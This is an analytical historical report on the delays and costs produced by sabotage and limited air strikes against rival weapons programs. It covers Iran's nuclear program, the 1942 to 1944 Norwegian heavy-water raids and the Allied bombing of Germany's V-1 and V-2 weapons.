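# Delays achieved by sabotage of rival weapons and technology programs, 1942 to 2026

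## How delay and cost are measured

Since the Second World War, states have tried now and then to slow a rival's weapons program by damaging it. The Allies and the Norwegian resistance attacked a heavy-water plant that supplied German nuclear research. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged uranium equipment in Iran around 2010. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and struck the country again in February 2026. Most of the targets were nuclear, but states have also attacked rocket and missile programs. How much time does the attacker gain, and does it cost less to destroy a program than to build one?

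This report covers attacks meant to delay or stop a program without conquering the country that runs it. They include planted explosives, faulty parts slipped into a supply chain, malicious code, the killing or intimidation of scientists, and limited air strikes. A strike counts as limited if it targets the program's own sites, even during a larger war. Embargoes and treaties can serve the same purpose but are a separate subject.

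Researchers study covert sabotage and air strikes together partly because there are few cases of either. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), applies a stricter test and finds arguably three discriminate attacks: a sabotage campaign in Norway and air raids in Iraq and Syria. The better reason is that both methods have the same effect on a schedule. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, treat bombing a furnace and sabotaging it alike, as actions that make a task take longer. The two methods differ in whether the target notices and what it then does.

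A nuclear bomb needs a core of fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits readily, and enrichment raises that share to less than 5 percent for typical power reactors and about 90 percent for bombs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves little, so engineers link a hundred or more into a cascade. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium absorbs neutrons, and chemists then separate it from the used fuel. Many reactors need a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium-235. Graphite and heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind,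 are both moderators. Either one allows a reactor to run on unenriched uranium, which made heavy water a worthwhile target for a raid.

### Three things called delay

Officials and journalists use "delay" for at least three quantities. The outage is the time until a damaged plant or part works again. The program delay is how much later the whole program reaches its goal because of the attack. The time to a bomb, which an attack may lengthen, is how long a state would need to build a weapon if it decided to. All three are measured in months or years, so it is easy to swap one for another by accident or on purpose.

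The delay to a program can be much shorter than the outage at a damaged facility. In July 2020, an explosion at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, destroyed a centrifuge assembly building that had taken five to six years to construct. K. Campbell, a former US military intelligence officer writing for ClearanceJobs, estimated that this delayed the nuclear program by two or three months at most, and possibly not at all. Iran could keep enriching with more than 6,600 centrifuges elsewhere, most of them an older model that the lost building had no part in developing. Campbell distinguished performance, which was close to perfect because the building was destroyed, from effectiveness, which was poor.

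Time to a bomb is an estimate of capability, not a scheduled date. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials estimate it from two parts: the time to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, often called breakout, and the time to finish the remaining work on the weapon itself. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a state can run, how much uranium it holds and how enriched that uranium is. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran's breakout time was at least a year. By March 2022 it was as little as a week, because Iran had installed more and better centrifuges and stockpiled uranium that was already most of the way to weapons grade. In April 2022 the State Department estimated that the work on the weapon would take about another year.

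Officials had assumed at the time of the agreement that enriching uranium and building the weapon could go on side by side. If so, the longer job sets the total, and Iran in 2022 was about a year from a bomb, not a week. Enrichment could have taken most of a year longer without delaying the bomb. An attack that stretched breakout from one week to six months would have greatly improved the breakout measure but might have moved the date of a finished weapon very little. In the case study by Brown and colleagues, an imaginary state that bought its highly enriched uranium would also still need 208 weeks to finish its first weapons.

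US intelligence judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. A state that has not decided to build a bomb has no completion date to push back, so a strike can lengthen the time it would need to build one without delaying a program in the strict sense.

The argument over the June 2025 strikes on Iran mixed up program delay, breakout time, time to a bomb and outage. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, leaked within days, and later papersCite it differently. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* says it found that the strikes had set the program back by "maybe a few months", which is a program delay. Nephew (2025), in *Did the Attacks on Iran Succeed?*, says it found that they had added a few months to breakout time. Mark Cancian and Chris Park, in CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions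 on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, cite it at one point as suggesting that Iran could have a weapon in nine months, which is a time to a bomb. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said that Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites, which is a claim about outage and could be true together with any of the others. Cancian and Park point out that the time to restore a program is not the time to a weapon, and that much of the quarrel came from using an estimate of one to answer a question about the other.

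### From outage to program delay

Program delay compares what happened with the counterfactual, the course the program would have taken without the attack. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, yet the estimate often depends on it. If the Osirak reactor was Iraq's path to a bomb, Israel's 1981 strike on it delayed that bomb by years. But later evidence, as Braut-Hegghammer reports in the Belfer Center brief, indicates that Iraq wanted the reactor for know-how, not to make plutonium for weapons, and that the attack set off a far more determined effort. The outage is the same in both accounts, but the program delay may be years in the first and zero or even negative in the second. Disputes over the heavy-water raids likewise depend on what Germany would have built with the water.

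Given a counterfactual, the arithmetic is short:

**program delay = max(0, outage − slack) − time regained through the reaction**

Slack is how long a program could go without the damaged part before anything else had to wait. The "max" keeps the first term from falling below zero, because a part that is back in service before it is needed causes no delay. The reaction is whatever the target changes because of the attack, such as more money, deeper sites or faster enrichment.

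Slack is the time a task can slip without delaying the whole project. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, by Harney, Brown and colleagues, describes making a first small batch of bombs as an industrial project of linked tasks, from refining ore to final assembly. The longest chain of tasks sets the finishing date, and tasks off that chain have slack. Brown and colleagues report that military planners typically assume the best targets lie on the longest chain. They give a small counterexample in which attacking any task on that chain delays the project by two weeks. Attacking a certain task off the chain delays that task by six weeks, and since it has two weeks of slack, the project finishes four weeks late.

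They then applied the method to an invented country and a project of about 200 tasks. Without interference, the country finishes in 260 weeks. If an attacker delays the two tasks chosen to cause the most disruption and the country never notices, it finishes in 356. If it does notice, it can switch to another enrichment technology and pay to speed up other work, which brings the total down to 348 weeks and recovers 8 of the 96 weeks lost. Further attacks added less delay. In runs that gave the builder a budget of $380 million, the first attack added 56 weeks and the second 34, while the best plan the software found for four attacks added about 18 weeks more than two attacks did. The study's costs are fictitious and its outages are inputs, so these results are not evidence about a real program. A later model, *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, makes the task lengths uncertain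 and lets the attacker wait and choose targets as information arrives.

The 2009 model cannot produce a negative delay, because its builder is already working as fast as its means allow before the attack. A reaction can therefore recover no more than the time lost. Real programs often run below full speed because they lack money or political interest. If an attack persuades a half-hearted government to commit to its program, the program can finish earlier than it would have without the attack.

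Braut-Hegghammer expects the target's reaction to depend on how far along its program is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too costly and struggle to find suppliers. One that can already make fissile material will rebuild faster, has more invested in continuing, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. States in between could respond either way. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a plausible hypothesis, and three cases are too few to test it. The reaction can also add to the delay, in which case the last term of the formula is negative and subtracting it increases the total. CSIS notes that Syria never rebuilt its reactor, and that the killing of Iranian scientists could frighten others away from the work.

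### Two ways to compare costs

Whether destroying was cheaper than building depends on what "building" means. The replacement ratio is the cost of the attack divided by the cost of rebuilding what it destroyed. The delay ratio is the cost of the attack divided by what the target spends on its program during the delay. A replacement ratio below 1 means that destroying was cheaper than building, and a delay ratio below 1 favors the attacker.

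An invented case shows that they can disagree. An attack costs 5 million dollars and puts a plant out of action for 6 months. The program had 4 months of slack, spends 10 million a month, and pays 3 million to rebuild the plant. With no reaction:

- program delay = 6 − 4 = 2 months
- replacement ratio = 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67
- delay ratio = 5 ÷ (2 × 10) = 0.25

The attacker spent 5 million, which was too much for the damage to the plant, but the sabotage held up a program that spent 20 million during the delay. Any delay longer than half a month would have brought the delay ratio below 1.

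Now suppose the attack alarms the target's government, which adds shifts and regains 3 months. The program delay is 2 − 3 = −1 month, so the program finishes a month ahead of its old schedule. The replacement ratio is still 1.67, because nothing about the plant has changed. The delay ratio has no useful value, because the attack did not delay the program.

The delay ratio counts all spending during the delay as lost, but other parts of a program usually continue and produce something for the money, so the ratio tends to overstate what the attacker achieved. Neither ratio includes what the target spends to build deeper underground or hire guards, or the harm the attacker suffers in retaliation.

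Published figures often use a different denominator, as two studies of Stuxnet show. Rebecca Slayton, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, for a setback of under three months. Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, estimates one dollar of attack for every seven of defense. The defense figure, about $34 million, is a rough estimate of what Iran spent on protecting its nuclear program. Iran would have spent most of that with or without Stuxnet, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of rebuilding or the time lost. Slayton also observes that both sides valued the fate of Iran's program at far more than either spent, and an attacker who thinks that way may accept a ratio well above 1.

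### Who estimates delay

Nearly every estimate of delay comes from someone with a stake in it. Attackers want their attacks to have worked, and President Trump said that the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the Iranian sites. On July 2, less than two weeks after the strikes, *Pentagon now says Iran strikes set nuke program back 1-2 years* (Schogol, 2025) reported the Pentagon's more modest estimate of a one-to-two-year delay. The incentive can reverse later, when a government that wants to strike again has reason to stress how much survived.

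Targets may also understate the damage to protect their prestige and convince the attacker that bombing is futile, or exaggerate it to deter another raid and hide what remains. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has done some of both. In mid-2025 he conceded heavy damage but told American media that the program could restart quickly, according to Jewish Insider's *Pentagon spokesman* (2025). In March 2026 he described the enriched uranium as buried under rubble, with "no plan" to recover it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

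Intelligence agencies have more information than outsiders, but they answer to governments that ordered the attack or must decide on the next one. The head of the CIA reportedly shared Israel's view that the 2025 strikes had set Iran back "many years", while the Defense Intelligence Agency's leaked draft put the delay at a few months. An agency also risks more by missing a bomb than by warning too soon, which probably shortens its estimates of the time to a bomb and makes the remaining threat look larger. Some numbers become prominent because they are useful. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the breakout timeline had helped in explaining the 2015 agreement and "selling it politically".

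Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, can count machines and weigh uranium if the target country lets them in. Because they need its consent, they have a reason to use mild language about it. They also have a reason not to declare a program over, since it would then no longer need inspectors. In Iran, they have had no access to the bombed sites since the strikes of June 2025, and the Congressional Research Service still described the program's status as unclear in an October 2026 update.

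Historians assess the delay last and have the best evidence, including the target's own files and testimony from people who worked there. Their judgments can overturn earlier ones, as happened with Osirak. But the witnesses have interests too. Saboteurs' memoirs tend to present their raids as important, and a scientist whose project failed may prefer to blame the bombing.

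## The raids on Norwegian heavy water, 1942 to 1944

Germany's wartime uranium project depended on heavy water, and nearly all of it came from one factory at Vemork, in the mountains of southern Norway. The Allies attacked that supply four times between November 1942 and February 1944, three times with ground parties and once with bombers. The supply stopped, and Germany never built a working reactor. Heavy water was a real bottleneck for the project, but German officials had given up on a bomb before the first attack.

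### Why heavy water, and why Vemork

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and within a year the German army was running a uranium project. Its leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, concluded in December 1939 that natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction if combined with heavy water or very pure carbon. In a chain reaction, neutrons from each split atom go on to split at least one more. By the summer of 1940, German physicists understood that a reactor would produce plutonium.

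In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured how far a slow neutron travels through graphite, on average, before being captured. He got about 35 centimeters, but the correct figure is about 50, according to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020). Impurities such as boron had probably absorbed neutrons. The Germans gave up graphite as a moderator, while Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago used a purer grade to achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942.

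Bothe's measurement was one reason the Germans chose heavy water over graphite, and cost was another. According to Waltham's *An Early History of Heavy Water* (1998), they recognized that impurities were probably to blame for his result and worked out how to refine the graphite further, but the army's ordnance office ruled out trials because of the cost. Popp and de Klerk's *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023) cites a 1980 analysis which found that a larger graphite reactor would have worked even if Bothe's figure had been correct. It estimates that choosing heavy water delayed the project by two years.

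A ton of ordinary water contains no more than 150 grams of heavy water. An electric current splits ordinary water slightly more readily than heavy water, so the water left over becomes richer in the heavy kind, but collecting a useful amount takes enormous quantities of water and power. *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) contains Ole Kristian Grimnes's history of the raids and a memoir by Joachim Rønneberg, who led the most famous one. Grimnes explains that Norsk Hydro had built the world's largest water-splitting plant at Vemork by 1929. The company wanted hydrogen for fertilizer and had the cheapest hydroelectric power in Europe, whereas German firms got their hydrogen from coal. Norsk Hydro began selling heavy water as a by-product in 1934, when it was a laboratory curiosity.

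Germany invaded Norway in April 1940 and soon raised heavy water production from about 20 liters a year to about a ton. Hydro's company history, *1943*, gives a rate of 100 kilograms a month by the start of 1942, and the Germans wanted more. At the end of 1941 the German chemists Paul Harteck and Klaus Clusius proposed a second plant in Germany. Waltham writes that the ordnance office preferred Norway because it was cheaper. The project therefore continued to depend on one cellar in occupied Norway.

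### What the Allies believed in 1942

British intelligence knew much more about the heavy-water plant at Vemork than about German nuclear research. Leif Tronstad, a chemistry professor who had helped design the plant, escaped to England in the autumn of 1941 and stayed in touch with people who worked at Vemork. By May 1942 the British secret services had established only that the German research was continuing, not how large it was or whether it aimed at a bomb.

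The British had nonetheless decided that spring to stop production at Vemork. According to Grimnes, they did so because the Allies' own research suggested that a bomb was feasible, German scientists had the same basic knowledge, and German demand for heavy water was hard to explain except by nuclear work.

### The four attacks

On November 19, 1942, two Halifax bombers left Scotland, each towing a glider. The gliders carried 34 British soldiers, who were to land near Vemork, meet four Norwegians who had parachuted in a month earlier, and blow up the plant. Both gliders and one bomber crashed in bad weather. The crashes killed some of the men, and the Germans executed the survivors they captured. In all, 41 soldiers and airmen died (Science Norway, *Heavy water mission that failed*). The plant was untouched, and the Germans found a map that identified it as the target, according to the National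 Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017).

The four Norwegians stayed on the plateau through the winter, living partly on reindeer. Six more, under Rønneberg, parachuted in on the night of February 16, 1943, landed about 25 kilometers off target and lost five days to a snowstorm. On the night of February 27, nine men climbed down into the gorge below the plant, crossed the river and came up beside a railway line that the Germans had not mined. They wore uniforms to give the Germans less excuse to shoot local people in revenge. Rønneberg and one companion crawled in through a cable tunnel and laid charges of about 4.5 kilograms on the 18 cells used for the last stage of concentration. Rønneberg shortened the fuses from two minutes to thirty seconds, and a Norwegian workman delayed them by asking for his glasses. Nobody died on either side, and all nine escaped.

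By Grimnes's account, the sabotage put the high-concentration plant out of action for one and a half to two months and stopped production for five, probably because the repaired cells needed time to build up concentrated water again. Other sources report a loss of about 500 kilograms of heavy water. That is five months' output at the rate of early 1942, so the two figures may describe the same loss, and adding them could count it twice.

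General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, wanted to bomb the plant. Tronstad had argued against bombing because a hit on the factory's ammonia tanks could endanger the town of Rjukan, and because the heavy-water cells lay in a cellar under layers of concrete. American bombers attacked anyway on November 16, 1943. Grimnes counts 173 of them, while Hydro and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History count 140. The raid killed 21 Norwegians (22 by the museum's count) and heavily damaged the power station and the factory, but left the cells almost undamaged.

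The Germans then stopped making heavy water at Vemork because they feared that more raids would endanger the explosives production there. The bombers had ended heavy water production without hitting the equipment used for it, the reverse of what happened at Natanz in 2020.

The Germans then decided to ship the plant's remaining heavy water, in various stages of concentration, to Germany. The weakest point on the route was a railway ferry across Lake Tinnsjø. Three Norwegian saboteurs put a time bomb in its bow, and on Sunday, February 20, 1944, the ferry sank with most of the cargo. Fourteen Norwegians and four Germans died, on a day when the ferry had fewer passengers than it would have had on a weekday. The saboteurs had timed the bomb to explode where rescue would be easiest, but the ferry left late.

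The four attacks killed about 80 people, at least 35 of them Norwegians who died in the bombing and on the ferry.

### How much heavy water Germany lost

Jomar Brun, who had managed the heavy-water plant before he too fled to England, later calculated that Germany received 2.5 tons from Vemork and might have had twice as much without the attacks. His estimate looks reasonable if output would otherwise have stayed near its early 1942 level of 100 kilograms a month. At that rate, the additional 2.5 tons would have taken 25 months to produce, nearly the whole period from the February 1943 sabotage to the end of the war.

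Whether another 2.5 tons would have mattered depends on how much a reactor needed. Heisenberg and his colleague Robert Döpel estimated in 1942 that they could reach a chain reaction with about 5 tons of heavy water and 10 tons of uranium metal. They had just measured, for the first time, more neutrons leaving a test assembly than its neutron source supplied. The assembly exploded in June, and the project lost 140 kilograms of heavy water, more than a month of Vemork's output. The first American heavy-water reactor, which started up in May 1944, could hold about 6 tons.

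In the spring of 1945, in Germany's last attempt at a working reactor, Heisenberg's group hung 664 uranium cubes on wires in a tank of about 1.5 tons of heavy water. They worked in a cave at Haigerloch in southwest Germany. Physicists usually measure such an assembly by its multiplication factor, *k*, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction sustains itself if *k* is 1 or above, and otherwise dies out when the experimenters remove the neutron source.

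Heisenberg maintained after the war that the assembly had come close to criticality, and that a little more uranium or almost 50% more heavy water would have been enough. An Italian team calculated in 2009 that *k* had been only about 0.85, and many historians adopted the figure. Park, Zhao and colleagues found in *Nuclear Forensics of the B8* that the figure rested on a misreading. Heisenberg had recorded a ratio of 6.7 between neutron counts at two places in the apparatus. The Italian team took this for the ratio of all neutrons to those from the source, which gives *k* = 1 − 1/6.7 = 0.85. They had also simplified the chains of cubes into solid cylinders, which lowers the calculated *k*.

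With the real geometry and measured purities, Park and colleagues get a neutron multiplication factor of 0.938. They calculate that Heisenberg would have needed at least 1,500 cubes and 3,390 liters of heavy water to reach 1, but he had only 664 cubes and 1,400 liters. His claim that he had nearly reached that point was wrong by a wide margin. *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg's B-VIII Reactor* (Park, 2022), an earlier paper by the same lead author, put the heavy water shortfall at only about 1,000 liters, so the result is sensitive to the details of the model.

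Uranium was easier for the Germans to obtain than heavy water. Silicon Republic's *Researchers reveal how close the Nazis came to building a nuclear reactor* reported that about 400 more cubes existed elsewhere in Germany. But Park found that adding 470 cubes to the original tank would have lowered *k* slightly, because they would have displaced heavy water and left too little between them to slow the neutrons. The 1,500 cubes in the later calculation weigh about 3.5 tons, and German industry had produced enough refined uranium for 5 tons of metal. The Germans had also shipped 370 tons of uranium oxide from Belgium that the project never used.

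The newest estimate of the minimum is 3,390 liters of heavy water, or about 3.75 tons, which is more than Germany received but less than Brun thought it might have received. Germany's rival research groups had divided the deliveries among themselves. Karl Wirtz, who worked with Heisenberg on the reactor experiments, claimed after the war that pooling all the uranium and heavy water would have been enough for a chain reaction. But the 2.5 tons Germany received comes to only about 2,260 liters, a third less than the estimated minimum. On these figures, the raids kept Germany from a working reactor, provided its physicists would otherwise have combined their stocks and found a good arrangement for the uranium cubes.

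We can roughly estimate the delay by assuming that Vemork had kept producing 100 kilograms a month and that nobody had wasted or divided the water. Germany would then have had about 3 tons by November 1943 and the 3.75 tons needed for the reactor around the middle of 1944. The February sabotage alone would have moved that date to about the end of 1944, and the halt in November moved it beyond the end of the war. The raids therefore delayed the reactor by ten months or more, but the full delay is unknown because Germany surrendered first.

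That date could be too early or too late. The Germans were installing new equipment at Vemork and hoped eventually to make enough heavy water for one reactor a year, which would have brought the date forward. But they were also disorganized. Heisenberg kept using uranium plates for a year after Kurt Diebner, who ran the army's rival experiments, had got better results with cubes. The Berlin bunker for a large reactor was not ready until the spring of 1944, so any heavy water supplied earlier would have had to wait.

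### A reactor or a bomb

After the war, Diebner called the loss of Norwegian production "the main factor in our failure to achieve a self-sustaining atomic reactor." As the head of a failed project, he had a motive to blame the enemy, but the reactor calculations broadly support him. They also show that the shortage of heavy water was not the only problem, since he and Heisenberg had competed for the available supply.

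Popular accounts often turn this claim about a reactor into one about a bomb. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside*, an essay for the raid's 75th anniversary, credits the February sabotage with letting the United States overtake Germany and suggests that it may have prevented a German victory. But the United States had already overtaken Germany. Fermi's reactor had been running for almost three months by the time of the raid, and no German assembly ever matched it.

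Grimnes argues that the attacks had nothing to do with Germany's failure to build a bomb. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the minister of armaments, that Germany could not produce one because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer wrote in his memoirs that he dropped the bomb project by the autumn of 1942, after the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years. The gliders did not take off until that November. A small effort to build a reactor, perhaps to power submarines, continued, and Grimnes accepts that the shortage of heavy water was probably one reason it failed. He also cites the effort's low priority and the bombing of German cities, which forced the laboratories to move.

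Grimnes and Diebner hardly disagree, since one is discussing the delay to a bomb and the other the delay to a reactor. Historians who have studied the campaign closely also tend to make modest claims for it. Per Dahl, who wrote a history of heavy water in the war, called the February sabotage "a qualified success" because it interrupted production only for a time. In *A daring raid*, a review of Neal Bascomb's book on the saboteurs, Harris (2016) describes the lost months of production as one problem among many for a project that was short of money and divided by quarrels.

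Even a working reactor would not have brought Germany a bomb soon. The United States, with immense resources, needed two years and seven months to get from Fermi's first chain reaction to its first test of a plutonium bomb. At that pace, a German reactor that started in mid-1944 would have led to a bomb in early 1947. Germany would also have had to build large production reactors and a plutonium separation plant under bombardment, and it had begun neither.

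Popp and de Klerk doubt that the physicists were trying to reach a chain reaction. They note that the project did no work on plutonium or the physics of a bomb, had no cyclotron (the particle accelerator needed to study plutonium) for most of the war, and ran its reactor experiments without control rods. They infer that Heisenberg and the ordnance office held back on purpose, so that no visible success would tempt the regime into a bomb program. If they are right, the sabotage delayed even the reactor by less, because more heavy water would have gone to people who did not mean to use it. But the missing control rods are weak evidence. Reed explains that Heisenberg wrongly believed a reactor would stabilize at about 800 degrees Celsius, which would have made rods seem unnecessary. Reed considers the scientists' story of deliberate failure self-serving and thinks they developed it after hearing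 of Hiroshima.

Popp and de Klerk also argue that a serious German program with an early start might have produced a few plutonium bombs before the war ended, with the first ones costing around 100 million Reichsmarks. It would probably have used graphite, or built heavy-water plants at home as the Americans did, so Vemork might not have been a bottleneck.

### What each side paid

According to Popp and de Klerk, the whole German uranium project cost about 10 million Reichsmarks (2 million dollars) between 1939 and 1945 and employed fewer than a hundred people. The American bomb project cost 2 billion dollars. Germany spent 2 billion Reichsmarks on rockets, about 200 times what it spent on uranium, and the Allies bombed the rocket sites too.

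The German project spent an average of about 28,000 dollars a month over six years, so the five months without production in 1943 correspond to about 140,000 dollars of spending, and a ten-month delay to 280,000. A single new American heavy bomber cost more than 200,000 dollars. The Allies lost a four-engined Halifax bomber and 41 trained men in the glider operation alone. Only the February sabotage could plausibly have had a delay ratio below 1, and only if the failed attempt before it is not counted. The ratio for the whole campaign was almost certainly above 1, because the German project spent so little that hardly any attack could have cost less than the spending it delayed.

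The replacement ratio is harder to estimate. The Germans had the blown-up cells working again within two months, which suggests a small repair bill. Waltham reports that Norsk Hydro suffered 16 million kroner of damage over the whole war, or roughly 3 million dollars, more than Germany spent on its entire uranium project. Most of that was probably bomb damage to the factory and power station. A replacement ratio for the air raid would count all of the bomb damage in the attackers' favor, including damage to fertilizer equipment they were not trying to destroy. The loss also fell on Norsk Hydro, a company in an occupied country, and not on Germany, which never paid the company even for the heavy water it took.

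The cost of an Allied plant gives a better estimate of the value of what Germany lost. The United States paid 2.8 million dollars to add heavy-water production to an existing hydrogen plant at Trail, in British Columbia, and about 700,000 dollars a year to run it. Planners expected about 6 tons of heavy water in the first year. Replacing Vemork with a similar plant would have cost Germany more than the rest of its nuclear project combined. Its attempt to build one at home dragged on until the end of the war amid disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben over prices and patents.

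### What the raids were worth to the Allies

The Allies could not make these comparisons in 1942. They were about to spend 2 billion dollars on their own bomb, partly because they feared Germany would build one first. Compared with that effort, sending a few aircraft and a few dozen soldiers was a small commitment, and a reasonable precaution even if the danger of a German bomb was slight.

Cutting off heavy water could stop Germany from building a bomb only if its scientists had rejected the alternatives. Fermi's success in December 1942 proved that graphite could replace heavy water in a reactor, and enriched uranium offered another way to a bomb. German scientists had rejected both, but the Allies did not know that when they planned the first attack.

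The case for the raids also weakened as the war went on. Grimnes writes that from the spring of 1943 the British were coming to believe that the Germans did not expect an atomic weapon in time for the war and were giving the research low priority. But they were not certain, and an intelligence analysis of November 1944 still found it "extremely difficult to form a definite opinion" about the purpose of the German work. The bombing and the sinking of the ferry, which caused all the Norwegian civilian deaths in the campaign, came after the British had begun to worry less. These two attacks also did the most to keep Germany from building a reactor, because the plant had recovered from the sabotage of February 1943.

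## The bombing of the German V-weapons, 1943 to 1945

The Allies put far more effort into stopping Germany's V-1 flying bomb and V-2 rocket, both meant for London, than into stopping its uranium project. From August 1943 they bombed the weapons' research center, factories, depots and launching sites. Officials on both sides recorded what they spent and lost, so rough cost ratios can be calculated.

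### Two unfinished weapons

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet that carried 1,870 pounds of explosive about 150 miles, according to *Preemptive Defense* (Gruen, 1998), an official US Air Force history. It was slow enough for fighters and guns to shoot down. The V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, carried slightly less explosive about as far, but it arrived faster than sound and nothing could stop it in flight.

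Neither the V-1 nor the V-2 was ready in mid-1943. The German air force had begun the V-1 only in 1942. It started building launching ramps in France in August 1943 and had usable numbers of the weapon by April 1944. The V-2 had flown 190 kilometers in October 1942, and its factory at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, was almost ready to open, but the rocket did not work well enough to use. Michael Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* describes training launches the following winter in which the rocket tended to break up on the way down.

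A British scientific intelligence report of June 1943, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, said that the Germans were having trouble controlling the rocket and would probably prefer to wait until 1944, but that Hitler wanted it within months. It said the only "readily apparent" countermeasure was to bomb Peenemünde. British experts thought the rocket weighed 60 to 100 tons and carried a warhead of two to eight tons, but it actually weighed about 12.5 tons and carried a one-ton warhead.

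### The raid on Peenemünde

On the night of August 17, 1943, the Royal Air Force (RAF) sent 596 bombers to Peenemünde, and 560 of them dropped about 1,800 tons of bombs. The crews aimed first at the housing estate, hoping to kill the engineers while they slept. A decoy raid drew the German night fighters to Berlin, but some reached Peenemünde in time to attack the last wave. The RAF lost 40 bombers, with 245 men killed and 45 captured.

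The target markers fell about 3 kilometers off, so many of the first bombs hit Trassenheide, a camp where more than 3,000 foreign laborers were shut in barracks or behind barbed wire. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the raid killed 732 or 735 people on the ground, 500 to 600 of them foreign laborers. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Bombing of Peenemünde* reports that the dead included 18 concentration camp inmates working on the rocket.

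The bombs destroyed at least three-quarters of the housing and damaged or set fire to at least 25 buildings in the development works. They barely damaged the wind tunnel, the guidance buildings or the production plant. The only irreplaceable loss to the project was Walter Thiel, who led the work on engines. From the air the damage looked so bad that the RAF canceled its plans for follow-up raids.

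### How long the raid delayed the V-2

John Searby, who directed the bombers over the target, claimed a delay of six months. His account, published by The National Archives, also says that 250 scientific workers died, more than most counts give for all Germans killed. The Germans gave lower figures for the delay. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote of six to eight weeks, and General Walter Dornberger, the head of the rocket program, later said four to six. The British official historians considered Dornberger's figure anecdotal but accepted that attacks on Peenemünde and other sites might have delayed the V-2 by two months. New Zealand's official history, published by NZETC, also gives two months, but for the whole air campaign.

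The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American study of the bombing's results, called the raid on Peenemünde "not effective". Its staff could not visit the site, which was in Soviet hands. The economic historian Adam Tooze judged the raid highly successful, because Germany then had to move the production of 12,000 missiles across the country.

These judgments differ partly because the raid interrupted both work on the factory and flight testing, and the program could absorb much more delay to the factory. Neufeld argues that if the factory had opened sooner, it would only have produced defective rockets that the army could not have fired. Flight testing had little or no slack, because engineers could not fix the rocket without launching it. Test launches resumed on October 6, seven weeks after the raid, and that gap is close to the program delay estimated by Goebbels and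 the official historians. One to two months is therefore a reasonable estimate.

The V-2 was also late for other reasons. The Germans had planned to begin firing both weapons on January 15, 1944, but the first V-2 hit London nearly eight months later, on September 8. Neufeld lists the raid, the factory's move and a shortage of ground equipment among the causes but blames the long delays on the difficulty of the technology. He also notes that the army had accepted impossible deadlines to sell the program, so the gap between the planned and actual dates overstates any delay from bombing.

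### The move underground

Within days of the raid, the German leadership decided to put rocket assembly underground. Allied bombers had already damaged the other two assembly sites that summer, at Friedrichshafen and Wiener Neustadt, while aiming at nearby factories, without knowing what they had hit. The new plant, called the Mittelwerk, occupied tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany.

The move underground cost some time, though probably less than its scale suggests, because the engineers were still correcting the design while the tunnels were being equipped. It also gave Germany a factory that the Allies found very hard to bomb. Iran later buried enrichment plants to protect them in the same way. Gruen calls the Peenemünde raid a tactical success and a strategic failure, because it showed the Germans how seriously the Allies took the weapons and led them to move production out of reach.

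Concentration camp prisoners suffered for that protection. At first they lived and worked in cold, dusty tunnels with almost no sanitation. In the National WWII Museum's interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld estimated that up to 25,000 people died in the Mittelbau camp system, about 30 percent of those who passed through it. He attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2, twice as many as V-2 strikes killed.

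In the spring of 1943, before the raid, the program's managers had agreed to use camp prisoners as slave labor, and by June a small camp had opened inside the Peenemünde factory. Prisoners would have built the rockets even without the raid, but it moved the work to tunnels, which were probably deadlier than the factory on the coast would have been.

### The Crossbow campaign

The Peenemünde raid opened a campaign that the Allies later named Crossbow. Ten days after the raid, 187 American bombers attacked Watten, in northern France, where the Germans were building an enormous concrete bunker. British intelligence expected the damage to set construction back three months. The V-2 was so far behind schedule that delaying the bunker made no difference, and the German army launched its rockets from trailers that could set up almost anywhere. The RAF was still attacking Watten and similar bunkers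 in the summer of 1944, using 12,000-pound bombs.

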